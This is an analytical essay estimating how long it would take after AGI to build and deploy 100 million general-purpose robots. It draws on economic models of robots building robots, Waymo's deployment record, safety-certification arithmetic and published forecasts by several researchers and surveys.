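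The results don't depend heavily on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. After he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable, the average rate was 0.54 a year. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39, which means doubling every 21 months. He found no reliable data for China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, but he expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

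### Getting there from today's economy

The 15-month figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift to the right mix would take. Binder imagines a planner who, from the day full automation becomes possible, decides how much each of 71 industries should produce and invest. The planner wants the fastest growth but must not let consumption fall below its present level.

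Different industries grow at very different speeds. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest of the industries that matter, since it is already a large part of the economy and power stations take a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, because making anything requires it. The table shows his results for energy output, in years:

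| Assumptions | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours, no construction delay | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Around the clock, no construction delay | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Around the clock, half-year delay, half of output saved | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Around the clock, one-year delay, 30% of output saved | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

Allowing for delays and consumption, Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second doubling is faster because most of the change in the mix of industries has happened by then.

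Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of the existing capital is housing, shops and hospitals, which people still need and which would make poor factories.

### Why growth could keep accelerating

Binder's first two estimates keep technology fixed, so growth is very fast but eventually settles at a steady rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate, because industries usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. If robots and the other machines cost half as much to build, the same output buys twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

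They found no trustworthy data on how fast this happens for robots, so they guess from other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. In their data, the economy as a whole needs three doublings of production to halve its costs.

If this continues, doubling times would shrink quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The next three doublings would take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and the whole series, even if endless, would take less than five years. Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling time from shrinking. Davidson and Hadshar suggest the fruit fly as a rough guide to how short it could get, since a fruit fly population can double in days and the fly has at least a simple brain.

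Learning curves are less convincing for the whole loop than for a single product. Forethought acknowledges that if any kind of capital gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, and nothing can replace it, it could hold back everything else. Cheaper robots also wouldn't shorten physical delays such as the time concrete takes to set.

Binder takes an engineering approach instead. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, if firms choose methods suited to cheap labour and fast growth. They would no longer need offices for human staff. They could build machines that cost less and wear out sooner, since the economy would outgrow a machine designed to last 30 years long before it wore out. They could also return to methods from as early as 1947, when factories used more workers and less equipment.

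Delays matter more at this speed. If machines take six months to enter service, raising their annual output from one to two times their own cost shortens the doubling time only from 12 months to 7, because a larger share of the capital is still under construction.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers technology that does not yet exist at scale. A solar power system designed to last only one year might take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build it, so energy alone would not prevent the economy from doubling within weeks. Binder does not claim that the whole economy could double that fast. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up, since they need longer supply chains, and he finds them harder to analyse from basic physics.

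### Prices and abilities

The input-output tables measure nearly everything in dollars, and each industry in them is an average of many products. Binder has no data on a robot industry, so he models one as a mixture of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. His model therefore can't represent a shortage of precision reducers, the tightest limit in Denain and Rivière's study, because it only requires enough machinery in general.

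One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar objection about advanced chips, which come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that firms can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He admitted that he had not studied the problem in detail and that his tables might obscure it by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry. The reader was not persuaded and still questioned whether any amount of spending could expand the chip industry so quickly.

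The assumed prices also matter more than Binder suggests in his later summary, where he writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a robot body that costs ten times as much, together with ten times the computing, reduces the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33. The economy then takes 25 months to double instead of 15, which is a large change, though growth is still extremely fast.

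Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for a single robot depends on prices in another way, because it values the robot's work at today's wages. If millions of robots compete for the same jobs, that value will fall, and so will the return on buying a robot. Binder's model mostly avoids this problem because it counts what machines need to make more machines, not what they earn.

Neither method shows that robots can do the work. A robot could sell for $30,000 and still be unable to thread a cable behind a wall. Binder accepts that his model assumes full automation. In his view, economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that their claim is about technology, not economics.

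### When some tasks still need people

Automation might also be almost complete, leaving a few tasks that only people can do. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. If robots can do everything in a steelworks except repair the furnace, the number of furnace repairers limits how much steel it can make.

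Binder replies that the limit could be very high. If people have to do a share h of the work, and everyone whose old job disappears moves to what is left, output can grow by a factor of

1 / h

before it needs more people. If one task in 20 needs people, output can grow 20-fold. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at 15 months each, and he expects AI to have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

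His arithmetic is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's argument, because a 20-fold limit is still finite, but he differs with them on how much that limit matters. His answer also depends on displaced workers being able to do the remaining tasks. A former bank clerk may not be able to repair a furnace, or may not live near one. If only a tenth of the displaced workers could retrain or move, output would reach its limit much sooner.

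### Whether anyone would build it

A planner who knows every industry's needs years in advance is an unrealistic model of investors, who may doubt that the robots work, build too many of one kind of factory, or wait for someone else to go first. The planner also has to be very patient, because keeping consumption at today's level means saving more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth.

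Binder finds that saving matters less than it seems to. Even if people consumed 80% of output, much as they do now, energy production would double in under six years, assuming factories ran around the clock and construction had no delays. Saving more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up growth any further, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

His other answer, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, doesn't require a planner. He supposes that some investors put a fixed share of the country's output each year into a separate set of fully automated industries, which reinvest everything they make. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. Going from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings, and for each halving the automated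 industries must double one more time, which takes about a year. A few enthusiasts could therefore start the process if they could buy every kind of machine they needed in the right proportions.

They would also need a reason to continue. Another reader asked Binder who would buy the output of an economy that doubles every month, since nobody wants a new car every other day. A third reader suggested that governments might want the output for an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries start level and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect rival powers to invest heavily, but it is less clear that a country without serious rivals would go through ten doublings.

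Governments could also delay or ban construction. Even if slow permits meant that new buildings took an average of two years to become usable, the doubling time with factories running around the clock would rise only from 11 months to 17. A ban would stop the loop, but Binder doubts that bans would last, because the industry would move to a state or country that allowed it, and that place would soon be much richer. His argument is strongest for a country the size of the United States or China, because a small country that allowed the industry would still have to import chips and machine tools, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell.

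### Possible or likely

The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". This is largely correct. Binder's model calculates what happens if machines can do all the work in heavy industry and people let them, but it doesn't estimate how likely either condition is.

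Erdil and Besiroglu take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, but think high confidence in it is unwarranted because the prediction applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. They list nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is more skeptical. It predicts that AI will accelerate science and technology, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude below the explosive ones. It attributes those forecasts to models in which output can keep rising along with capital. Binder's model has this property, since doubling every kind of capital doubles output.

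The assumption that doubling every input doubles output is better supported in Binder's model than in the earlier ones, because he bases his figures on what hundreds of real industries use. Two identical steelworks, each with the same supplies, should make twice as much steel as one. The assumption is most likely to fail where something can't be doubled, such as suitable land, public tolerance or the number of people who can do the last few jobs that aren't automated. His figures are therefore best read as estimates of how fast the loop could run without such limits.

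### What the loop does to the gap

The loop can't reach full strength until robots can do almost all of the work. If robots do half the tasks involved in making robots, the same number of people can make at most twice as many. If robots do 95% of the tasks, the limit is 20 times as many. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate. So the loop can only speed up what comes after the first capable robots.

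Even then, it takes several years to matter. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, Binder's model reaches about 20 million robots in the fourth year after full automation, and the number then doubles roughly every year. The table continues his trend and compares it with human-run industry that makes 7.5 million humanoids a year three years after a demand shock. It shows the number of years until each total:

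| Total | Binder's model | Human-run, output doubles every year | Human-run, output doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million robots | 6.3 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 1 billion robots | 9.6 | 9.5 | 18 |

The comparison is rough. Construction delays would push Binder's dates back. But his figures cover only the United States, and if the rest of the world built three times as many robots, the same totals would arrive two years sooner.

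For the first 100 million robots, then, the loop is not clearly faster than a human-run industry that doubles its output every year. But yearly doubling is more plausible with the loop, because a human-run industry would have trouble keeping up that pace as it ran short of workers. By sustaining it, the industry would reach 100 million robots about three years sooner and a billion more than eight years sooner.

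Using robots to build robots shortens the gap between AGI and 100 million robots by a smaller proportion if research takes longer to produce the first capable robot. Suppose it cuts the time from that first robot to 100 million from nine years to six. The gap then shrinks from 11 years to 8 if the first robot arrives two years after AGI, and from 29 years to 26 if it arrives 20 years after.

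## Allowing for slow deployment and the last human tasks

Production estimates count robots as they leave the factory, so they omit the deployment delay before those robots replace anyone. Timothy B. Lee expects this delay to be long, mainly because of what he has seen while reporting on delivery robots and self-driving cars.

### Repairs and thin margins

In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines an early humanoid that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days of use. A human body can work for decades, and its cuts heal. Lee agrees that costs would fall predictably once production of good robots was doubling every year, but he thinks repairs are a separate problem. He says a robot won't be economically viable if its elbow motor wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory.

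Whether he is right depends on how much the robot's work is worth. Forethought's robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. Suppose it needs three days of repair, costing $2,000, after every seven days of work. It would then do $168,000 of work a year and need $73,000 of repairs, so it would pay for itself in about 13 months instead of 5, which is still a good investment. But Forethought assumes that the robot does the work of six people. If it replaced only one, at $40,000 a year, the repairs would cost more than twice what its work was worth.

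Maintenance costs are hardest to cover when robots do low-paid work. Lee guesses that Starship's delivery robots spread slowly partly because they needed people to maintain them and earned little on each lunch they delivered. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger. Thin margins are therefore a good reason to expect a long wait before machines do all physical labour, but a weaker reason to expect one before they run heavy industry.

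### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The profit motive is strong because AI companies, she says, already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply. But Lee doubts that automation would increase output much. He suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the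 people are there to fix machines when something goes wrong. If so, the remaining know-how is about rare faults, which produce the least training data.

Lee's thought experiment is harsher than ordinary automation because the experts vanish overnight. A company that replaces its technicians gradually can keep them for years while an AI watches them work and asks them questions. The experiment is a good test of whether AI could survive without humans, but it exaggerates how much the need for know-how would delay automating a factory already running. Automating a new factory far from the experts is harder, and Lee suggests that this distance may be holding back chipmaking in the United States.

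Collier also objected that a chip factory depends on many suppliers whose work is less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Her reply depends on robots becoming general, so it isn't evidence that they will.

### When someone has to be on site

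Lee expects many jobs to end up 95% to 99% automated. A machine bolted to the floor is often cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, as long as a person carries parts to it and repairs it. Firms would then add more of these machines, and more people to tend them, instead of paying for a robot that could do everything.

Binder replies that displaced workers can take on the remaining tasks. He calculates that output could then grow 20-fold if one task in 20 still needed people, or 100-fold if only 1% of the work did.

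But the calculation treats human work as if it could be pooled, and much of it is scattered. A person at a remote mine might be needed for only five minutes of an eight-hour shift, which is 1% of the time, but still have to be there for all of it. The limit then depends on the share of workers who have to stay, which can be much larger than the share of tasks. If a site has n workers per shift and people still have to do a share h of the work, the number who stay is hn, rounded up to a whole person. The same total workforce could then run more such sites, by a factor of

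n ÷ (hn rounded up).

| Workers per shift today | Limit if people do 1% of the work | Limit if people do 5% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 100 | 100-fold | 20-fold |
| 1,000 | 100-fold | 20-fold |

Binder's reply therefore works well for a steelworks but badly for a two-person crew that repairs telephone lines. Automating 99% of the crew's work is no better than automating half of it, because one person must still go. Travelling technicians could raise these limits wherever a fault can wait a day. Redesigning the equipment could also raise them. Lee himself says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

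### Self-driving cars as a measured case

Robotaxis show how long deployment has taken for one kind of physical work. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

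The service has since spread, but not quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that fully autonomous rides began in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, and that the service was in 15 cities in November 2026. Bloomberg figures in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) suggest that more than half of the cars are in those two areas.

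Safety recalls give the best count of Waymo's fleet. Two recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently every car Waymo had, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) gives 3,791 for a similar recall in the spring. If both recalls covered the whole fleet, it grew by 18% in about seven months. At that rate, it would double about every two and a half years and reach a million cars in about 19 years.

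That rate may not last, because growth has been uneven. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In October 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*). But the company had already claimed "over half a million trips every week" in May (quoted in WPXI, 2026, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*). It may just have been repeating a round number, but more detailed data from California's regulator also show modest growth. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 8% above April's peak (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

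Waymo's trouble has come from unusual situations, and ordinary crashes don't explain the slow spread of driverless cars. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). But California barred the cars from its freeways in November because they kept driving into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It had already suspended freeway driving for more than two months earlier in the year.

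People also still do much of the work around the cars. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped a car about 4 times for every 100 rides. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft earns a fee for maintaining, charging and cleaning Waymo's cars, and in October it opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there. Lyft's chief financial officer told Sriram (*Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*) that robotaxis would need "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI. Waymo's service isn't clearly profitable yet either. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

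### What carries over to robots

Robots will probably also meet their most unusual problems only after thousands of them are at work. Waymo's cars ran into flooded roads and police roadblocks whether or not anyone had foreseen each one. Some of these problems are easier to fix in software, because a company can update every machine at once. After one of its cars drove into floodwater on 20 April, Waymo restricted the whole fleet by the end of the day. But machines that run the same software also have the same faults, and the first fix may fail. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the cars' illegal passes of stopped school buses came after Waymo said it had installed a fix.

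The comparison with Waymo is too pessimistic for factory robots. A robot at a workbench can usually stop safely when it is confused, which a car on a freeway can't. A factory owner also doesn't need a new permit for each city. And Waymo had to build its driving software without AGI. Recognising that a lane is closed, or that a police officer who has stepped out of view still wants the car to wait, requires general understanding more than driving skill. If AGI supplies that understanding, much of Waymo's eleven years before its first public service was research that robots could skip.

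The comparison is too optimistic for general-purpose robots in other ways. Driving is one task on roads built to common rules, and the car was already a cheap, durable product with widespread repair shops. Waymo mostly had to replace the driver, while a robot company has to develop the body, find suppliers and set up repairs for a machine that does hundreds of different jobs.

Robotaxis are therefore a reasonable guide to robots that work among the public, such as those in homes, streets and hospitals, but a poor guide to the factories that Binder's argument depends on.

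### Proving that a robot is safe

A factory can fence off an industrial arm and cut its power when someone opens the gate. But cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall over, possibly onto someone. In 2025, robot makers were still helping to draft an international safety standard for machines that have to balance.

Even with a standard, it takes a lot of experience to show that serious accidents are rare. If a fleet works for N hours without seriously injuring anyone, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about

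3 / N

injuries per hour. To show that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without such an injury. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take ten years to collect them, while 10,000 robots would take 38 days.

Certification should therefore get faster as the number of robots grows, if regulators let the first 10,000 start work. Companies can collect some of the hours with robots fenced off from people, but those hours are weak evidence of how a robot behaves around a toddler. One serious injury lengthens the test, and a major software update may restart it. This is another reason to expect robots in factories years before robots in homes.

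### How quickly organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general argument for slow deployment in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, because people and institutions take time to change how they work. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because owners had put them where the steam engines had been. The gains came once firms redesigned whole factories around production lines. The four stages in their newsletter are a later version of this argument.

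Binder thinks AGI will spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, especially in software, because a firm doesn't have to redesign itself to hire someone competent. He also notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. That speed is weak evidence about robots, since trying a chatbot takes a minute and requires no equipment.

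This reply is also in some tension with Binder's argument that firms can redesign work to suit simple robot hands. A robot that needs redesigned work is more like the electric motor than a newly hired worker, because the motor became really useful only after firms redesigned their factories around it.

His best answer is that an industrial explosion would consist mostly of new factories, which firms can design for robots. Hospitals, building sites and existing factories would take longer to automate. Slow organisational change is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that today's jobs will be replaced quickly than to doubt that a new automated industry could be built alongside them.

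### People working under AI direction

If AGI arrives before good robots, firms can use it to direct human workers. Forethought describes workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches what they do and advises them in real time. The AI would also use the recordings to improve the whole factory, and coordinate people on large projects as conditions change. None of this requires better robots, so it could start soon after AGI if workers and regulators accept it.

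Forethought estimates the effect on physical output by multiplying three factors:

| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3-fold | top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | office workers move into manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. It calls the work a rough research note, and all three factors are uncertain.

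The figure for workers measures how much they differ now, not how much advice improves them. Some of the best workers are stronger or have practised for twenty years, and advice through an earpiece can't replace either. Anthropic's robot dog exercise offers only a little support, because those beginners were mostly connecting and programming a robot, and written advice helps most with that kind of work.

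The figure for firms may partly count the same gain twice, since some firms are ahead because they employ better workers. Others are ahead because they have newer machines, which advice alone can't provide. But the estimate could be too low for poorer countries, where many firms are much further behind the best, unless bad roads and unreliable electricity are holding them back.

Forethought cites no study for the last factor and says only that it "could easily be another 2X". Twice as many workers won't produce twice as much without more equipment. In a common economic model, output rises with the amount of labour raised to the power of about 0.6, labour's approximate share of income. If better workers and more workers together amount to four times as much labour, with the same machines, the total gain is

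4^0.6 × 3 ≈ 7-fold.

Night shifts would get more out of existing machines, but many steelworks and chemical plants already run around the clock. If each of Forethought's factors delivers only half of its extra output, the total gain is 1.5 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.5-fold. That would still be an enormous change, so we can be more confident that directed workers could matter a great deal than that the gain would be tenfold.

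### Whether cheap workers delay robots or pay for them

Robots are less attractive to buy if AI direction makes human workers more productive. Forethought's robot replaces six people because it works three times as many hours as an average worker and is twice as productive per hour. If AI direction makes people as productive per hour as the robot, the robot replaces only three. Its work is then worth $120,000 a year at today's wages, and it pays for itself in 10 months instead of 5. If competition from former office staff also halves manual wages, it takes 20 months.

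A good robot would still sell at that price, but a poor one might not. If a $100,000 robot can replace only one average worker, it pays for itself in two and a half years today. If the worker's output doubled and the wage halved, the robot would need ten years to pay for itself and would probably wear out first.

Wages might rise instead. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers as soon as automated factories look profitable, and he thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. These workers would help build the robots. Denain and Rivière found that the need to build new factories and a shortage of reducers would limit production. Well-directed workers could put up buildings faster and run reducer plants at night. The workers' cameras would also record huge amounts of skilled manual work, but not the sense of force that Brooks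 considers essential.

On balance, AI-directed labour probably brings the first 100 million robots closer, because robot makers would be short of factories and parts at that stage. But it probably delays the automation of the last tasks. A person with an earpiece who can repair a furnace or climb a telephone pole is a cheap alternative to a robot that firms would have to develop for that job alone. As long as firms depend on such people, those people can refuse to work.

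## Combining the estimates and comparing published forecasts

Adding research, production and deployment times gives a forecast of the gap between AGI and 100 million general-purpose robots at work. The three sets of inputs below are illustrative and cover a range of views an informed person could hold. None is a published forecast.

T is again the research left when AGI arrives, in years at the present human pace, and s is the share that AI cannot shorten. In all three sets, AI does the rest 20 times faster, so

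gap = T × (s + (1 − s) / 20) + production time + deployment delay.

| Input | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research left at the present pace (T) | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Share AI cannot shorten (s) | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Research time after AGI | 1.0 years | 6.7 years | 24.8 years |
| Production time | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| Deployment delay | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
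| Gap | 6.0 years | 14.7 years | 38.8 years |

By the earlier estimates, human-run industry needs about nine years to build 100 million robots if its output doubles every three years after a fast start, and about six if output doubles every year. Doing it in four years probably requires robots to help build robots in several large economies at once. Even nine years would be fast by past standards. Deloitte expected the cumulative total of industrial robots to reach about 5.5 million in 2026, one eighteenth of 100 million.

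The estimated deployment delays have the weakest support, because nobody has yet put general-purpose robots to work in large numbers. The estimates are based on most of the first 100 million robots going to factories, warehouses and other places where the owner can adapt the job. For robots in homes and hospitals, even five years might be too short.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the medium gap of 14.7 years and changes one input at a time to its value in the short or long set.

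| Input changed | Gap with the short set's value | Gap with the long set's value |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI cannot shorten (5% or 60%) | 10.0 years | 20.4 years |
| Research left (10 or 40 years) | 11.4 years | 21.4 years |
| Production time (4 or 9 years) | 12.7 years | 17.7 years |
| Deployment delay (1 or 5 years) | 13.7 years | 17.7 years |

Each of the research inputs can change the gap by about ten years, twice as much as production time can. AI's speed on the rest of the research matters much less. The medium gap would be 14.1 years if AI worked 100 times faster than people, and 16.8 years if it worked only 5 times faster.

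The two research inputs, the years of research left and the share AI cannot shorten, also multiply each other. Having 40 years of research left instead of 10 adds only three years to the gap if AI cannot shorten 5% of it, but almost 19 years if AI cannot shorten 60%. The amount of robotics research left therefore makes little difference to the forecast of someone who expects simulation to replace nearly all physical testing.

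Each year that AGI is delayed, human engineers keep working, which shortens the gap by about seven months in the long set, four months in the medium set and five weeks in the short set.

The short and long sets are extreme because every input in each set points the same way. The inputs are correlated. If robots turn out to need a much better hand, engineers will have more research to do, and more of it will involve physical tests. The hand will also use more scarce parts and probably break more often. The long gap is therefore much more likely than the one in 625 chance it would have if its four values were independent and each had a one-in-five chance. A forecaster who picks the pessimistic value for every input should still check whether those values have a common cause.

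### When stages overlap

Adding the stages assumes that each one starts only when the previous one ends. If they overlapped completely, the gap would be as long as its longest stage, which is 4 years in the short set, 6.7 in the medium and 24.8 in the long. The actual gap is probably between these figures and the sums.

Suppose that in the medium set, companies start building factories two years before the research is finished. Suppose also that the last robots to arrive take one year to start useful work instead of two, because their owners have learned from earlier ones. The gap then falls from 14.7 years to 11.7.

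Companies are already trying to overlap the stages. Tesla started making Optimus while its hands, durability and AI still needed work. A new hand design could make the machines that build the old one worthless, so investors will start production early only if they believe the design is nearly final. Early robots can also shorten the research by collecting data, an effect the formula doesn't include.

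### What individual forecasters expect

Most forecasters give a date for either a physical milestone or a cognitive one, so readers have to infer the gap between them. The next table covers forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, Rodney Brooks, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. It also includes the research group AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers and the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

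| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A billion robots a year | About 1 year after superintelligence | About 1 year from superintelligence |
| Huang | Useful general-purpose humanoids | A few years from March 2025 | Near zero if AGI arrives around 2030 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Median under 10 years |
| Brooks | First profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 | More than about 4 years if AGI arrives in 2031 |
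| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years | About 40 years if AGI takes 10 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better at every task; all occupations automatable | Medians of 2047 and 2116 | None, because both include physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | None, because it dates only the start |

Cotra's forecast limits her gap even without a date for AGI. AGI, as defined here, has not arrived, so the gap can't be longer than the time from now until the physical milestone. If self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, the gap is more likely than not to be under ten years. However, her forecast covers more than robots. It assumes that companies automate physical production in parallel with software and that AI becomes much more intelligent, and it allows for self-replicating biological machines.

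The same reasoning puts Lee's median gap at no more than 50 years, which is much less informative. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. But in their debate, Cotra recalls him writing that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If that happened and self-sufficiency took 50 years, the gap would be about 40 years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long developing bodies will take once AI is clever enough to control them.

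Lee takes a less extreme view, expecting the first 100 million robots 10 to 20 years after a working prototype. Production and deployment together take 5, 8 and 14 years in the three sets above, so only the long set falls within his range. Adding 6.7 years of research to his estimate gives a gap of 17 to 27 years. He thinks AI-directed human labour could fill a decade or more of the wait for robots that can do everything affordably.

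Huang and Brooks made their forecasts six months apart in 2025. Huang told journalists that the problem was "a few-years-away", according to Scientific American. Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. That milestone comes well before 100 million robots, so the gap he implies before that total would be much longer than the table suggests. He also expects slow effects after the first profitable use, arguing that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as household electricity and container shipping, each took over 50 years of continuous use at scale to do so. Counting from 2035, that would mean a transformed economy after 2085. But reshaping an economy is a later milestone than putting 100 million robots to work, and none of his examples could help build more of itself, as robots might.

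Kokotajlo's gap is the shortest. In his scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates most cognitive work by 2027 or 2028. He also guesses that robot production would reach a billion a year one year after superintelligence. If superintelligence followed quickly after the automation of cognitive work, 100 million robots would be at work before 2030. But the scenario describes only one possible course of events, and its dates may not be his median estimates.

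In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill predict the order of events but not the dates. They expect AI-directed human labour first, then machines that can reproduce themselves, then manufacturing that places individual atoms. This order is compatible with any of the gaps above.

### Why the large surveys do not give a gap

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave all occupations a 50% chance of being automatable only by 2116. The 69-year gap between these forecasts doesn't measure the lag between cognitive and physical automation, because "every task" already includes manual ones.

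The difference is also hard to explain logically. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The answers are probably better evidence about how people react to the two wordings than about robots. The gap is much smaller for early dates, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The median for occupations also became 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests few respondents had a firm view.

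The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by defining AGI by non-physical work alone. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

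If human engineers need 20 more years of research from 2026, they will finish in 2046, so someone who also expects AGI in 2050 should expect the first capable general-purpose robot to come before AGI. It would therefore be a mistake to add the medium gap to 2050, which would put 100 million robots in about 2065. The medium set applies to AGI in 2050 only if robots would need 44 years of research from 2026 without AGI.

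Economists expect most adults to keep working. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the median economist expects 58.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% now. Part of that fall comes from an ageing population. A long gap between cognitive and physical automation would help to explain the forecast, but so would a late AGI or new jobs for people.

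### An accidental gap forecast on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from thousands of people. Two of its oldest questions about AGI differ in whether the AI must perform a physical task. An AI counts as "weakly general" if it passes tests it can take through a computer, such as a Turing test, in which it must pass for human in conversation. To count as "general", it must also control a robot well enough to assemble a large model car from written instructions.

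One might therefore forecast the gap by subtracting one date from the other. In August 2025, the median forecast was April 2027 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and July 2032 in its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a difference of about five years. By late July 2026, the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, about four years apart. The difference shrank because forecasters postponed weakly general AI by 16 months and general AI by only three, not because they had become more optimistic about robots.

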